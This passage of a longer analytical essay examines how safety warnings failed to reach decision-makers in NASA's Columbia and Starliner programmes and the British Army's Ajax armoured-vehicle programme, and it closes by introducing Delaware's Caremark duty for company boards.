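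Foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. Early in the programme, engineers considered foam loss dangerous, since a light press of a thumbnail would mark parts of the shuttle's heat shield, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*. But the shuttles kept landing despite losing foam. The Board's later chapter, *History As Cause* (2003), estimated that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights with visible evidence, and may have come off somewhere on every mission. A few days after the accident, shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore held up a similar piece of foam and doubted that it could be the cause. Vaughan quotes him as saying, "We were comfortable with it."

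Challenger's managers had one evening to act, but Columbia was in orbit for more than two weeks. Staff found the foam strike on film the day after launch and emailed clips around NASA and its contractors. The film could not show what the foam had done to the wing, so engineers wanted military cameras to photograph it in orbit. The Board's account, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, describes three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

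The requests for images came from different people, through informal contacts as well as up the line. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for someone with a formal requirement for images, found nobody and had the requests dropped. The engineers assessing the damage then had to show that they needed images, which they wanted mainly because they could not tell how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that they were having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described in 1986. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email protesting at the decision and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

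The damage assessment reached managers as a set of slides. The title of the key slide gave the impression that the test data were conservative, meaning that they overstated the harm foam could do. The fact that the real strike was far outside the test data appeared in the smallest text, at the bottom. The estimate relied on tests with foam pieces of 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit Columbia was about 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times larger. Every figure on the slide was accurate, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read it without realising that it concerned a threat to life. A spoken summary at the next meeting left out more of the uncertainty.

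Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, said during the investigation that nobody knew whether better images would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported. The Board later asked NASA to work out what it could have done to save the crew. NASA's answer included a rescue by another shuttle, which was risky but feasible if the damage was discovered within the first few days.

### What NASA changed

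The Board found that the headquarters safety office created after Challenger was not independent enough, because the shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work. It recommended a technical authority outside the programme that would set the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA's Technical Authorities and its Formal Dissent process both stem from this inquiry.

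The two changes address different failures. Under a technical authority, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times, and Ham would have had someone of equal standing telling her that the engineers' uncertainty was itself a reason to get images. Formal Dissent is meant for people like the engineer who did not send his email. It might not have helped Boisjoly, who told the Rogers Commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide. He had already given his view, so he saw no point in doing more.

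### Starliner

After the shuttle retired, NASA began to buy crew flights to the International Space Station from companies instead of owning the spacecraft. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing for Starliner and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for Crew Dragon, which has carried astronauts since 2020. Starliner made uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022 and had thruster failures on both. It launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024.

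As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA kept the capsule at the station for three months while engineers tested thrusters on the ground, then brought it back without a crew. The two astronauts, who had expected to be away for one or two weeks, came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

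NASA chartered an independent investigation team in February 2025 and published its 312-page report a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) gives a detailed account of the findings, which drew on 66 interviews with people from line engineers to senior managers. None of the three root causes was technical:

- NASA took a hands-off approach at the start of the programme and never gained enough knowledge of the spacecraft to accept it.
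- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during design, so the thrusters operated outside the range of conditions for which engineers had qualified them.
- The programme's culture put so much weight on having two successful providers that it accepted greater risk.

Tests before Starliner's 2019 flight had already shown that its thrusters could get hotter than their qualification limits. According to Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, the investigations after the uncrewed flights often ended before finding the cause, with a quick remedy or with the problem accepted as unexplained. NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat question, and the investigators concluded that this mischaracterised the severity of the risk. Starliner's managers therefore knew about the thruster problem, as Lunney had known about the joint, but they approved an account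 that understated it.

The schedule made this worse. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, more than two thirds of the time. A programme that launched on schedule would be in that position for only six months. Requalifying thrusters could easily take longer than six months, so it may never have seemed to fit the schedule.

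During the flight, engineers and managers disagreed about whether Starliner could safely bring the crew home, and there was yelling. Some felt that NASA had to show the craft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Interviewees described overly optimistic presentations that came across as lobbying, and one likened opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Nobody published an agenda for the mission management meetings, so people attended all of them in case the decision about the crew's return came up. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data.

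NASA also did not classify the thruster failures as a mishap or a serious close call while the crew was in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that doing so soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and its mishap reporting rules were ambiguous, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (2026). The category covers any damage above $2 million, and this flight's problems had cost about a hundred times that, as Isaacman acknowledged in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Classification also determined who had to be told in the Shuttle programme,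 where managers kept burnt O-rings out of Aldrich's files by not calling them anomalies.

### Why the newer channels were not enough

NASA had Technical Authorities and Formal Dissent throughout Starliner's development. These safeguards fell short partly because a technical authority can object only to what it knows about. NASA had bought a service rather than a vehicle, and it did not use even its limited contractual right to Boeing's data from flight simulator training. The Office of Inspector General thought that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space. The shuttle reforms assumed that the evidence was somewhere inside NASA and needed a route to the top, but much of the evidence about Starliner belonged to a contractor.

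Separate funding also protects a technical authority only from the programme manager. But the whole agency wanted two providers, and NASA has acknowledged that it let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. An engineer who opposed flying Starliner would have been opposing something her own senior managers wanted too. Appeals would not have solved this problem, since they end with the Administrator, and Isaacman believes that the leadership failures reached his predecessor's office.

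A culture that expects proof can also keep design risks from reaching leaders. A Formal Dissent needs a clear and sound rationale, which is hard to write when the cause of a failure is unknown. NASA was still trying to find the technical root cause of the thruster problems when it published the report.

However, the crew did not come home on Starliner, because the people with doubts prevailed after weeks of argument. The investigators found that crew safety was the main subject throughout. Officials in 2024 heard both sides and chose the cautious option, whereas the officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch in 1986 did not know that there was an argument. The investigators also praised the decision to dock, since backing away could have made the thruster problem worse. The reforms may have worked at the last stage, although the failures were visible and a rival capsule was available.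 The policy of having two providers, which the investigators listed as a root cause, made that capsule available.

The empty Starliner landed safely in New Mexico, but another thruster failed on the way down. If the one remaining backup had also failed, a crew aboard would have died, so the safe landing does not prove the doubters wrong. The near-miss experiments suggest that people tend to forget details like these after a flight ends well.

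Boeing did not dispute the findings. It thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems in the 18 months since the flight, along with significant cultural changes in line with the findings. Progress on the hardware has been slower than that implies. Space.com's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) describes an audit that found helium leaks and propulsion failures still unresolved in March 2026. As of June, the next flight, which will carry no crew, could be up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

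### How far to trust an inquiry

The Rogers Commission's main conclusion is that Moore and Aldrich would very probably not have launched if they had known. The evidence for this is largely testimony that officials gave after seven people had died. When William Lucas, Marshall's director, was asked whether knowing more would have changed his attitude, he replied that it certainly would have, if he had had the testimony he had heard that week. But he had learned on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended waiting for 53°F, and he told neither Moore nor Aldrich, because somebody had shown him a signed paper that settled the matter. The August 1985 briefing also counts against the Commission's conclusion, since headquarters officials heard a detailed account of the damage and flights continued. They had not heard about the cold, though, and an explicit recommendation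 not to launch is much harder to set aside than a list of past damage.

Documents written before the accident, such as the 18 pages and the single chart, are safer evidence than memories because their writers did not know the outcome. But investigators pulled the O-ring file because the O-ring had failed. A shuttle had thousands of critical parts, and the Commission had no reason to find out how many others had equally worrying files but never caused trouble.

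Feynman made a rare attempt to compare the part that failed with one that didn't. The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so he asked whether an investigator would have found the same neglect if one of them had failed. He found generally high-quality engineering and close attention to faults, but also slipping standards, much as with the boosters. Turbine blades had cracked after 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA had made 1,375 seconds the permitted limit, although the original rule required parts to run for twice the permitted time without failure. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, so slipping standards are a real warning sign but a poor predictor of which part will fail. Similarly, nearly all the flights that lost foam from the same place as Columbia did landed safely.

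An inquiry's findings also depend on what it sets out to look for. A historian writing in NASA (2006) compares the reports on the Apollo fire of 1967, Challenger and Columbia. The Apollo investigators blamed poor engineering alone, the Rogers Commission added management as a secondary cause, and the Columbia board gave organisational and technical causes equal weight. NASA may have changed over those years, but ideas about what counts as a cause had changed too. The Columbia board broadened its own mandate, and members of Congress had encouraged it to look beyond the physical fault. NASA asked the Starliner team to investigate technical, organisational and cultural contributors, and the team found all three.

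The inquiries are also not independent of each other. The Columbia board found normalisation of deviance, Vaughan's theory, in both shuttle accidents. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, and NASA's historians credit her with helping to persuade it to give social causes the same weight as technical ones. The theory may well be right, but the board's finding is not independent confirmation of it.

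The Starliner report has a different weakness. NASA commissioned it just after a change of government and published it under Administrator Jared Isaacman, who had flown twice on SpaceX's rival capsule. The team had finished its work before he took office, so his SpaceX flights are more relevant to how he presented the findings than to the findings themselves. Boeing also had a say in the redactions, which are heaviest in the sections on the helium leaks and the thrusters.

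Gehman acknowledged that his inquiry was selective. He told reporters that the Columbia board's report would have been thicker if the board had spent its seven months on all the good things NASA does (*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*).

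## The inquiry into the British Army's Ajax vehicle

In 2022 the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, commissioned an inquiry into Ajax, an armoured vehicle whose noise and vibration had reportedly injured soldiers during trials. He asked Sheldon to trace how the Ministry of Defence shares problems and passes them upwards. The inquiry was mainly about who had known of the problems, whereas the three NASA inquiries learned who had known while investigating what had gone wrong with a spacecraft.

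Ajax is a family of six tracked vehicles, only one of which, also called Ajax, has a turret and a cannon. General Dynamics builds them in South Wales. Its £5.5 billion contract is for 589 vehicles, according to Defense News' *Britain’s Ajax program involved ‘systemic and institutional’ failures* (2023). The Ministry of Defence ordered the design work in 2010 and production in 2014, before the design was finished. It had planned to adapt an existing vehicle, but then set 1,200 requirements that made the result more or less a new one.

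The programme's senior responsible owner (SRO) was an Army officer. The ministry's procurement arm, Defence Equipment and Support, managed the contract and took advice from scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

Sheldon read thousands of pages and interviewed many officials and officers. He found no evidence of misconduct and did not determine whether the vehicles were defective. He refers to people only by their jobs. His account covers late 2018 to mid-2021 and gives the Ministry of Defence's side, so General Dynamics might dispute parts of it. The ministry's earlier *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), by its safety director, David King, has more detail on the injuries.

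### A fixed date with a shrinking definition

The Army planned to reach initial operating capability in July 2020. The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022) defines this as the minimum capability that the ministry can usefully deploy. The ministry had set a date that it estimated it had a 50% chance of meeting.

By late 2018, after fifteen months of renegotiating the contract, the procurement arm forecast that the 45 vehicles in the original definition would not all arrive until September 2021. Witnesses told Sheldon that July 2020 was a "red line", because of the strategic need, the Army's reputation and the discipline a deadline gives a project. So the Army kept the date and changed the definition to about 25 vehicles, which soldiers could train on but not take to war. The SRO's note to the committee that approves the ministry's investments left out the September 2021 forecast.

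Early in 2019 a review team in the procurement arm advised that the schedule was unrealistic, and that the ministry did not seem to understand what had gone wrong since it last reset the contract. Nobody updated the committee. A senior officer had asked for a review by the end of August, but it never happened, apparently because people overlooked it.

The table sets what people in the programme knew or estimated beside what the SRO told head office.

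| When | Inside the programme | What the SRO told head office |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Original 45 vehicles not before September 2021 | Army will keep the date and "accept risk against the definition" |
| July 2019 | 30% chance of meeting the date, with extra staff | Amber: date "can still be met" |
| September to October 2019 | 10% chance | Amber: "challenging but remains achievable" |
| January to February 2020 | Eight of eleven critical milestones missed | Programme "just about there" |

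The percentages came from the Programme Director, who ran the Army's team under the SRO and had worked on Ajax since 2016. In July 2019 he brought the company, the procurement arm and the regiment together to work through the schedule. They concluded that even the reduced definition would not be met before January 2021 without further measures. The Programme Director's 30% figure assumed more staff, but the programme got no significant increase. The SRO could have warned head office at that point, but decided to keep trying to meet the date. Ministers received only one formal brief on the programme that year, a two-page document on 31 July that repeated the wording of his quarterly report.

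After the estimate fell to 10%, the SRO considered telling head office that the vehicles would not arrive in time. On 2 October he proposed a sentence saying so to the procurement arm's director of land equipment, adding that it "feels right". The director replied that "will not" was the wrong verb, and suggested saying that delivery "remains challenging and is therefore at risk. However, it is still achievable". The SRO's next quarterly report described delivery as "challenging" and "achievable" but left out "therefore at risk", though it repeated that the Army accepted some risk against the definition.

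The ministry defined amber as meaning that success appeared feasible and the problems resolvable, which is hard to reconcile with one chance in ten. But the SRO had reason to believe the director, whose organisation held the detailed schedule that the Programme Director lacked. The SRO's mistake was to accept the assurance without asking to see the schedule. Nobody knows what the assurance was based on, because the director declined to speak to Sheldon. In an email that September, the director had written that "people should not panic" and that this was "normal stuff in a hairy scary project".

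In January 2020 the procurement arm's project manager, who had been in post for six months, wrote directly to the SRO and the director. He reported that General Dynamics had missed eight of eleven critical milestones, and that the Army had received none of the 27 vehicles due by the end of 2019. The SRO still recommended keeping the date for entering service and changing its definition again, this time to leave out the version with the turret, which is the type actually called Ajax.

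That plan lasted until a meeting on 28 February, when the ministry's head of finance and a senior officer asked what evidence supported it. The procurement arm's team leader agreed that there was no up-to-date schedule that allowed for risk and had General Dynamics' agreement. The head of finance concluded that July was impossible, and wrote afterwards that learning of the delay had been "still quite surprising".

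Reporting did not become much more cautious. Officials rated a new date of June 2021 green until April 2021, when outside reviewers from the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, then the government's project watchdog, rated the whole programme red. By July 2021 nobody could confidently forecast a date.

Sheldon found that people who worked on the vehicles every day were much more pessimistic than their leaders. One manager told him that by January 2020 he had thought 2030 was a more realistic date for completing the fleet than the official date of 2025. The manager was recalling this later, but the Programme Director gave the SRO the 30% and 10% figures at the time.

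### Eleven months from the test track to the minister

The laboratory's scientists had questioned the vibration testing in their quarterly reports since 2014. In December 2018, after soldiers had motion sickness in company trials, the procurement arm issued a safety notice about high vibration on early vehicles. In the notice, it told crews to use a General Dynamics calculator to work out how long they could safely drive, and named a design change as the longer-term solution. The Ministry of Defence reviewers saw no evidence that anyone installed an engineering solution while soldiers were exposed to potentially excessive noise and vibration.

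In late 2019 soldiers from the Army's trials unit at Bovington in Dorset began rehearsing battlefield missions in Ares, the troop carrier. Vibration exceeded the limit on each of the first three days, and crews reported symptoms. The unit asked for measuring instruments on every vehicle and a rapid engineering solution. In February 2020 it recommended postponing the formal trials, because nobody had verified the calculator's data. It then accepted an arrangement under which crews could stop if they felt symptoms, and the trials began on 9 March. The pandemic halted them two weeks later. What followed in 2020, according to the two reviews, was this:

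- 6 May: The ministry's land safety regulator issued a report on serious safety concerns with Ajax, and withdrew it the next day. (King's team dated the report 4 May.)
- 22 June: Trials resumed.
- 9 July: Four soldiers went to the medical centre with possible vibration symptoms, and a fifth followed the next day.
- 14 August: Three soldiers reported possible hearing loss.
- 10 September: The Royal Navy's medical institute suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 km/h. Nobody did.
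- 21 September: The Household Cavalry, the first regiment due to receive Ajax, began training on it.
- 24 September: The Army postponed the next trials until somebody had analysed the cause of the noise and vibration.
- 9 November: The SRO banned driving.
- 13 November: The minister for defence procurement learned of the problem.

The regiment kept training for six weeks after the Army decided it did not understand the problem well enough to continue trials.

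The senior responsible owner and the heads of the procurement arm's land division knew about noise and vibration in general terms from the late spring or summer of 2020. Sheldon found that they did not realise until the autumn that the problem threatened the programme more than other hazards, or that it might already have hurt people. According to the Ministry of Defence review, officials told the minister's office about the concerns by telephone or in person on 9 November, four days before the date Sheldon gives for the minister learning of them, and described them as late discoveries.

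Head office had technically known for two years that General Dynamics might not meet the legal limits on noise and vibration. From 2018 the programme's quarterly reports listed a risk that the vehicle would not meet its requirements. The noise and vibration limits were one of eight uncertainties under that risk, and the reports gave them no particular prominence.

Trials resumed in March 2021, and further reports of injuries followed. In June the trials unit's commanding officer wrote that he was no longer content to hold the risk. On 25 June, after further vibration tests by an outside company, the SRO stopped the trials again.

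### Limits on use in place of a safe design

The Ajax safety case had three parts. In the second, the company and the procurement arm had to show that the vehicle was safe by design. In the third, the procurement arm and the Army had to show that soldiers could operate it safely. The two signatories completed the design part for Ares on 4 December 2019, thirteen months late and on the twentieth version. It stated that the vehicle was "not yet fully evidenced as Safe by Design" and identified 22 hazards for which the evidence was incomplete and limits on use would have to keep crews safe in the meantime.

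Limits on crews' exposure to noise and vibration came from a calculator. The laboratory's scientists did not think that anyone had fully validated it. In January 2020 they warned that it might underestimate both hazards, and in September they reported an error that had exposed crews to significantly more noise than anyone had thought. Under British rules, each extra 3 decibels halves the time a person can spend in the noise for the same daily dose, so if a calculator read 6 decibels low, a crew could stay inside four times as long as they should.

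The officials who accepted these limits argued that the early vehicles were never meant for war. Expert triallists, whom one witness compared to test pilots, would drive them first, and then one regiment would use them only for training. The team planned to relax the limits as evidence came in. Several of its senior members thought the scientists were perfectionists who behaved as if they could veto decisions, when their job was to advise.

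The weakness was that the next group of users arrived before there was enough evidence that the design was safe. Sheldon also concluded that time pressure played an important part, since the team's own experts thought the evidence insufficient. Officials told him that they felt unable to make the company run more trials. The contract required the vehicle to comply with the noise and vibration regulations, but officials found these hard to apply to a military vehicle.

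Members of the Army's capability safety team, which advised on whether equipment was safe to operate, had objected to the whole approach in September 2019. They wrote a brief to the Army's land equipment safety officer "to highlight that AJAX (all variants) is NOT DEMONSTRABLY SAFE". They asked whether the Army should "accept an unsafe vehicle and hope that training mitigates risks" that engineers ought to have removed. Nobody passed the brief to the major general in charge of the Army's equipment capabilities, who was responsible for operating safety.

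Building the vehicles while still designing them also made the safety test easier to pass. British safety rules require a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which involves weighing the cost of a remedy against its benefit. Suppose a quieter suspension costs £100,000 per vehicle. Fitting it to the 27 early vehicles would cost £2.7 million, and fitting it to all 589 after production would cost £58.9 million. As more vehicles are built, officials may be able to reasonably decline a remedy that was clearly worth buying earlier, although the vibration is the same.

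### Where the warnings stuck

Most of the people who held back information about vibration were waiting until they understood it. An engineer who passes a problem up for action is asking a leader to decide something, so normally needs evidence and a recommendation. An engineer can also pass a problem up just for awareness, for example by reporting that crews feel ill in the vehicle and that nobody knows why. The Army's risk policy of August 2019 explicitly allowed this, "to prevent future surprises". But under the Army's agreement with the procurement arm, staff were to resolve issues at the lowest possible level and escalate them by exception, and their behaviour was much closer to this than to the risk policy.

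The regulator's withdrawn report shows how hard it was to sustain a warning without proof. Members of the capability safety team approached the regulator shortly before the first lockdown and later sent it emails and documents, which its staff summarised. According to the Ministry of Defence review, the regulator retracted the summary because of concerns about the quality of the evidence and a lack of consultation. Those criticisms may have been fair, but better evidence required instruments in the vehicles, and the reviewers found no sign that General Dynamics had fitted any.

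Sheldon also describes a "leave it with me" attitude. People wanted to solve problems at their own level, did not want to bother overworked leaders, and tended to see escalation as a sign of failure. In April 2018 a senior scientist at the laboratory wrote formally to the procurement arm's team leader that the current safety case was unsound and that, if he was right, any trial might carry a high risk of an accident. He told Sheldon that he very rarely wrote such letters, and that similar ones had stopped programmes. The team leader replied, but said he could not get to the bottom of the concerns. Sheldon saw no evidence that anyone forwarded the letter to the SRO. The team leader had not understood how unusual it was, and nothing in the system alerted him to this.

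Safety risks in trials could be reported through a special line as well as the ordinary chain of command. The trials unit's commanding officer, a lieutenant colonel, was the first "duty holder", personally accountable for keeping risks to life tolerable. If he could not, he had to refer the risk to the next duty holder, the major general in charge of capabilities. The lieutenant colonel also reported to this major general in the ordinary chain of command, with one officer between them.

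In February 2020 the lieutenant colonel raised concerns about vibration through the chain of command, but not formally as a duty holder. Officers in the chain of command thought they should not escalate a matter that belonged to the duty-holder line, which nobody used formally until June 2021. The formal models showed the benefit of a second route on the assumption that people use both. In this case, the existence of each route gave people a reason not to use the other, although both led to the same man.

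In December 2019 the laboratory's Ajax team showed a newly appointed division head mostly the same slides that it had shown his predecessor in February 2018, and asked him to consider withdrawing from the work. He decided to stay and keep a thorough log of the advice. He reasoned that the laboratory was not responsible for safety, and expected the people who were responsible to deal with the concerns. The procurement arm had also discouraged the scientists from sharing technical concerns directly with the Army's safety team. For a long time, no one connected the crews' symptoms, the scientists' doubts and the medical centre's patients.

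Another defect was that the SRO's quarterly reports had room for only one opinion. He had heard two incompatible forecasts and passed only one upwards, so the committee could not know to ask about the disagreement. Sheldon treats this as typical of the programme's reporting. The SRO could have reported that the Programme Director put the chance at 10% and still disagreed with him.

Going outside the chain of command to the regulator may have helped, though the documents do not prove it. The regulator withdrew its report, but the concerns in it came up at several meetings in May and June 2020, around the time when senior people first heard about the vibration. Sheldon admired the courage of those who went to the regulator but thought that no programme could rely on people doing so.

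### Leaders who wanted to know

Fear of superiors seems to explain only part of why leaders did not hear of problems. Some team members felt unable to raise concerns during the contract renegotiation, and an audit in 2020 found the same. But witnesses told Sheldon that every leader had made clear that safety must never be compromised, while describing "a massive pressure to move the programme on". He found that senior people would have appreciated hearing about problems before the evidence was clear, and might have been able to help.

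The programme's leaders had little time to hear of risks. The SRO's letter of appointment allotted 30% of his time to Ajax. He also owned two other major programmes and had another full job, and the Programme Director struggled to get meetings with him. He took over in April 2019 and reckoned he needed nine to twelve months to develop an instinct for the programme, by which time the July 2020 date was nearly lost. He later told the Programme Director, "I've been hearing you, but I haven't been listening".

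The team leader was new, and so were almost all the people he relied on. Between January 2019 and February 2020 the procurement arm changed its team leader, its project manager, its director of land equipment and the head of its land division, who received no handover on any of his programmes. A new team leader would have found it very hard to say that a contract that had taken fifteen months to reset needed resetting again. In September 2019 he asked the director whether to brief the chief executive, and the director thought it unnecessary. The team leader told Sheldon that he regretted not going to the chief executive.

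Leaders also discouraged reports by not explaining what they did with them. Late in 2019 the procurement arm's commercial lead argued for withholding payment from General Dynamics over missed milestones. Senior managers decided to pay about 42% of what the company had asked for, to keep the project moving. The decision may have been sensible, but similar payments continued through 2020 and frustrated the staff, who thought their leaders were failing to hold the company to account. Senior people often didn't explain the payments to them, and staff who don't hear what happened to a concern can easily conclude that nobody acted on it.

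There is a serious argument for the people who kept problems to themselves, because an SRO who spent 30% of his time on Ajax would probably have attended to none of the laboratory's concerns if he had received them all. In January 2020 the laboratory had 144 open concerns about the vehicle and rated 73 of them red, including vibration. Even the safety team's forceful brief of September 2019 did not mention noise or vibration. Sheldon accepted that deciding what to escalate involves difficult judgement and that people should generally solve problems at the lowest level they can. This argument justifies sorting the concerns, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving out injuries to soldiers, which any SRO would have made a top priority.

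The message that did get through was the project manager's written brief of January 2020, which contained little speculation and listed many missed dates. Sheldon found more generally that senior leaders responded better to formal reports with a clear recommendation. This finding is in tension with his advice that people speak up before they have proof, because people tend to write such reports once they have it.

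### Twenty-four recommendations

Sheldon made 24 recommendations and described them as relatively small improvements that should add up. Eight concerned information and escalation, five the SRO's support and information, five the arrangements for checking on programmes, and four the relationship between the procurement arm and the laboratory. He saw a need for:

- briefing leaders for awareness as well as for action
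- reports to ministers that give a "warts and all" account and include dissenting voices
- a designated person outside the chain of command who can receive concerns and connect them
- written, structured briefs from junior staff, and answers from leaders explaining what they decided
- somebody to check whether the ministry carries out the recommendations of earlier reviews.

He also recommended that the officials running major programmes stay for at least five years, as Defense News reported. The government accepted 15 of the 24 recommendations and the other nine in principle.

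Ministers thought much of the problem was already solved. In its *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, the Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 2023 that detailed updates from the SRO to ministers would expose potential problems early. The SRO's new letter of appointment, from October 2021, required him to report honestly and to take issues he could not resolve to head office and, if appropriate, to ministers. Wallace told Forces News at the trials unit in February 2023 that he received a weekly report on Ajax and thought the remedies were in place.

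### The exercise of November 2025

The Army signed off Ajax's initial operating capability on 15 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), a record of Commons debates. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for defence procurement, announced it on 5 November.

Pollard knew the programme's history, and the day before the announcement he took what the second inquiry into Ajax called "the unusual step" of asking for reassurance about the safety risk. He asked the SRO, the commander of the Field Army, the Army's chief and deputy chief, and the national armaments director, who runs defence procurement. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that they reassured him, falsely, that the problems were in the past. Pollard later told the Commons defence committee that he had received written confirmation from the chief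 and the armaments director. According to Beyond the Vote, a website that collects politicians' speeches, he read out that the evidence "shows Ajax is demonstrably safe to operate". The Army's safety advisers had written almost exactly the opposite, in capital letters, six years earlier.

Just over a week after the announcement, the Army used Ajax in an exercise called Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. The Army stopped it after eight days because soldiers were reporting symptoms from noise and vibration. The first count was 35 soldiers and later ones were 33, probably because doctors found that two cases were unrelated to Ajax, as Soha's *Giám đốc chương trình thiết giáp Ajax bị sa thải* reports. Pollard paused training, and in December he also halted trials after another soldier fell ill.

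In January 2026 he withdrew the vehicle's operational status and announced that the SRO was no longer in post. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reports his finding that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level" and that briefings to ministers had not covered the full breadth of the risks. The next SRO might conclude that hiding risks ends careers, or that whoever is in charge when bad news arrives loses the job, which would be a reason to delay the news.

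### What the investigators found in 2026

In March a general from the procurement arm told MPs that investigators had found Ajax safe "when maintained and operated as designed", according to Shephard Media's *UK MoD clears British Army’s Ajax*. Portal Obronny's *Przyszłość programu Ajax pod znakiem zapytania. Kluczowy raport Ministerstwa Obrony Wielkiej Brytanii* reports that she also said track tension had changed during long cross-country drives, which affected the vibration, and that crews had not maintained the vehicles to specification. She denied that commanders had ignored the limits, and said crews would in future carry out checks every time they stopped.

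A month later, the Army's safety investigators reported that the symptoms came from a combination of causes, according to Shephard Media's *UK plans to adopt “phased approach to restarting” British Army Ajax programme*.

The general's explanation may be accurate, but it amounts to another limit on use. If Ajax stays within safe vibration only when tired soldiers check its tracks at every halt, it depends on them much as the 2020 vehicle depended on a spreadsheet. The ministry has partly conceded this serviceability problem. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that in November it approved another £2.2 billion for Ajax, mainly for maintenance and support, and, subject to trials, for an automatic track tensioner and better crew comfort.

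Pollard had also commissioned a second independent review, published on 30 November 2026, from Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority. Simcock found that when Pollard declared Ajax ready, it fell far short of what real operations required, with design and build faults that made it unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes him as writing that some soldiers thought the Army had used them as "crash test dummies", and that leaders often disregarded staff concerns. He found no evidence that anyone had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, and blamed optimism bias, poor communication and a failure to listen. Yeni Akit's *Altay Tankı gümbür gümbür gelirken ünlü tank projesinde kriz patladı* reports that he called the culture "toxic positivity",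 a tendency to ignore, suppress or deny bad evidence.

Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax* says of the review that the commander of Britain's land forces had advised that Ajax was not ready, and that the declaration went ahead without his approval. If correct, this would closely resemble what happened to the Programme Director's 10%. The claim needs caution, because it does not fit easily with the account in which the commander of the Field Army was among those who reassured the minister.

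Simcock wrote that many of the shortcomings he found had also been evident to Sheldon, although the programme's entire leadership had changed in between. He took this as a clear sign that the causes were cultural and systemic. It is good evidence against blaming a few individuals but weaker evidence for culture in particular, because the new leaders inherited the contract, the partly proven design and many finished vehicles as well as the programme's habits, and any of these could have led them to the same choices. Simcock also knew from Sheldon's report what to look for.

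The events of 2025 also cannot show that Sheldon's remedies don't work, because it is unclear how far the ministry applied them. In December 2025 an MP asked how the ministry would measure whether it had carried out the actions from earlier reviews. Pollard described the new review in his answer but named no measure, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Ajax Vehicles* (2025). Forces News' *Pick up the phone* reports that a separate review found inconsistent confidence in whistleblowing in defence, so staff may still lack an independent channel they trust.

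The events of 2025 show that a minister can be suspicious, ask the right question and still get the wrong answer. Pollard put his question to five people at the top. In 2019 and 2020, the Programme Director, the project manager and the scientists had made the accurate forecasts, while the people above them had been too optimistic. Pollard might have learned more by calling the trials unit, though generals would soon complain if a minister contacted lieutenant colonels directly.

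Simcock called Ajax a "cautionary tale" for other programmes but made no list of recommendations. The Army has restarted limited training. Soldier's *Ajax the show must go on* describes a safety system modelled on aviation, in which named people in the chain of command are separately responsible for operating and for maintaining the vehicles. Pollard has promised to base the next steps on evidence rather than artificial timelines. General Dynamics now reports to his office on quality every 30 days, whereas Wallace's reports were weekly.

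## Company boards in court and accident records: Boeing and OceanGate

The minister responsible for Ajax asked, but was falsely reassured. In a company, the equivalent of the minister is the board of directors, about a dozen people who mostly work elsewhere and meet every month or two. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who never ask. These suits make board minutes and slides public, so outsiders can see what managers told the board.

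### The duty to have a reporting system

In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen reviewed the settlement of a shareholder suit at Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty.

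*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) sets out how courts now apply this duty. Judge Morgan Zurn ruled on both Boeing suits described below. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. They must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were neglecting their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

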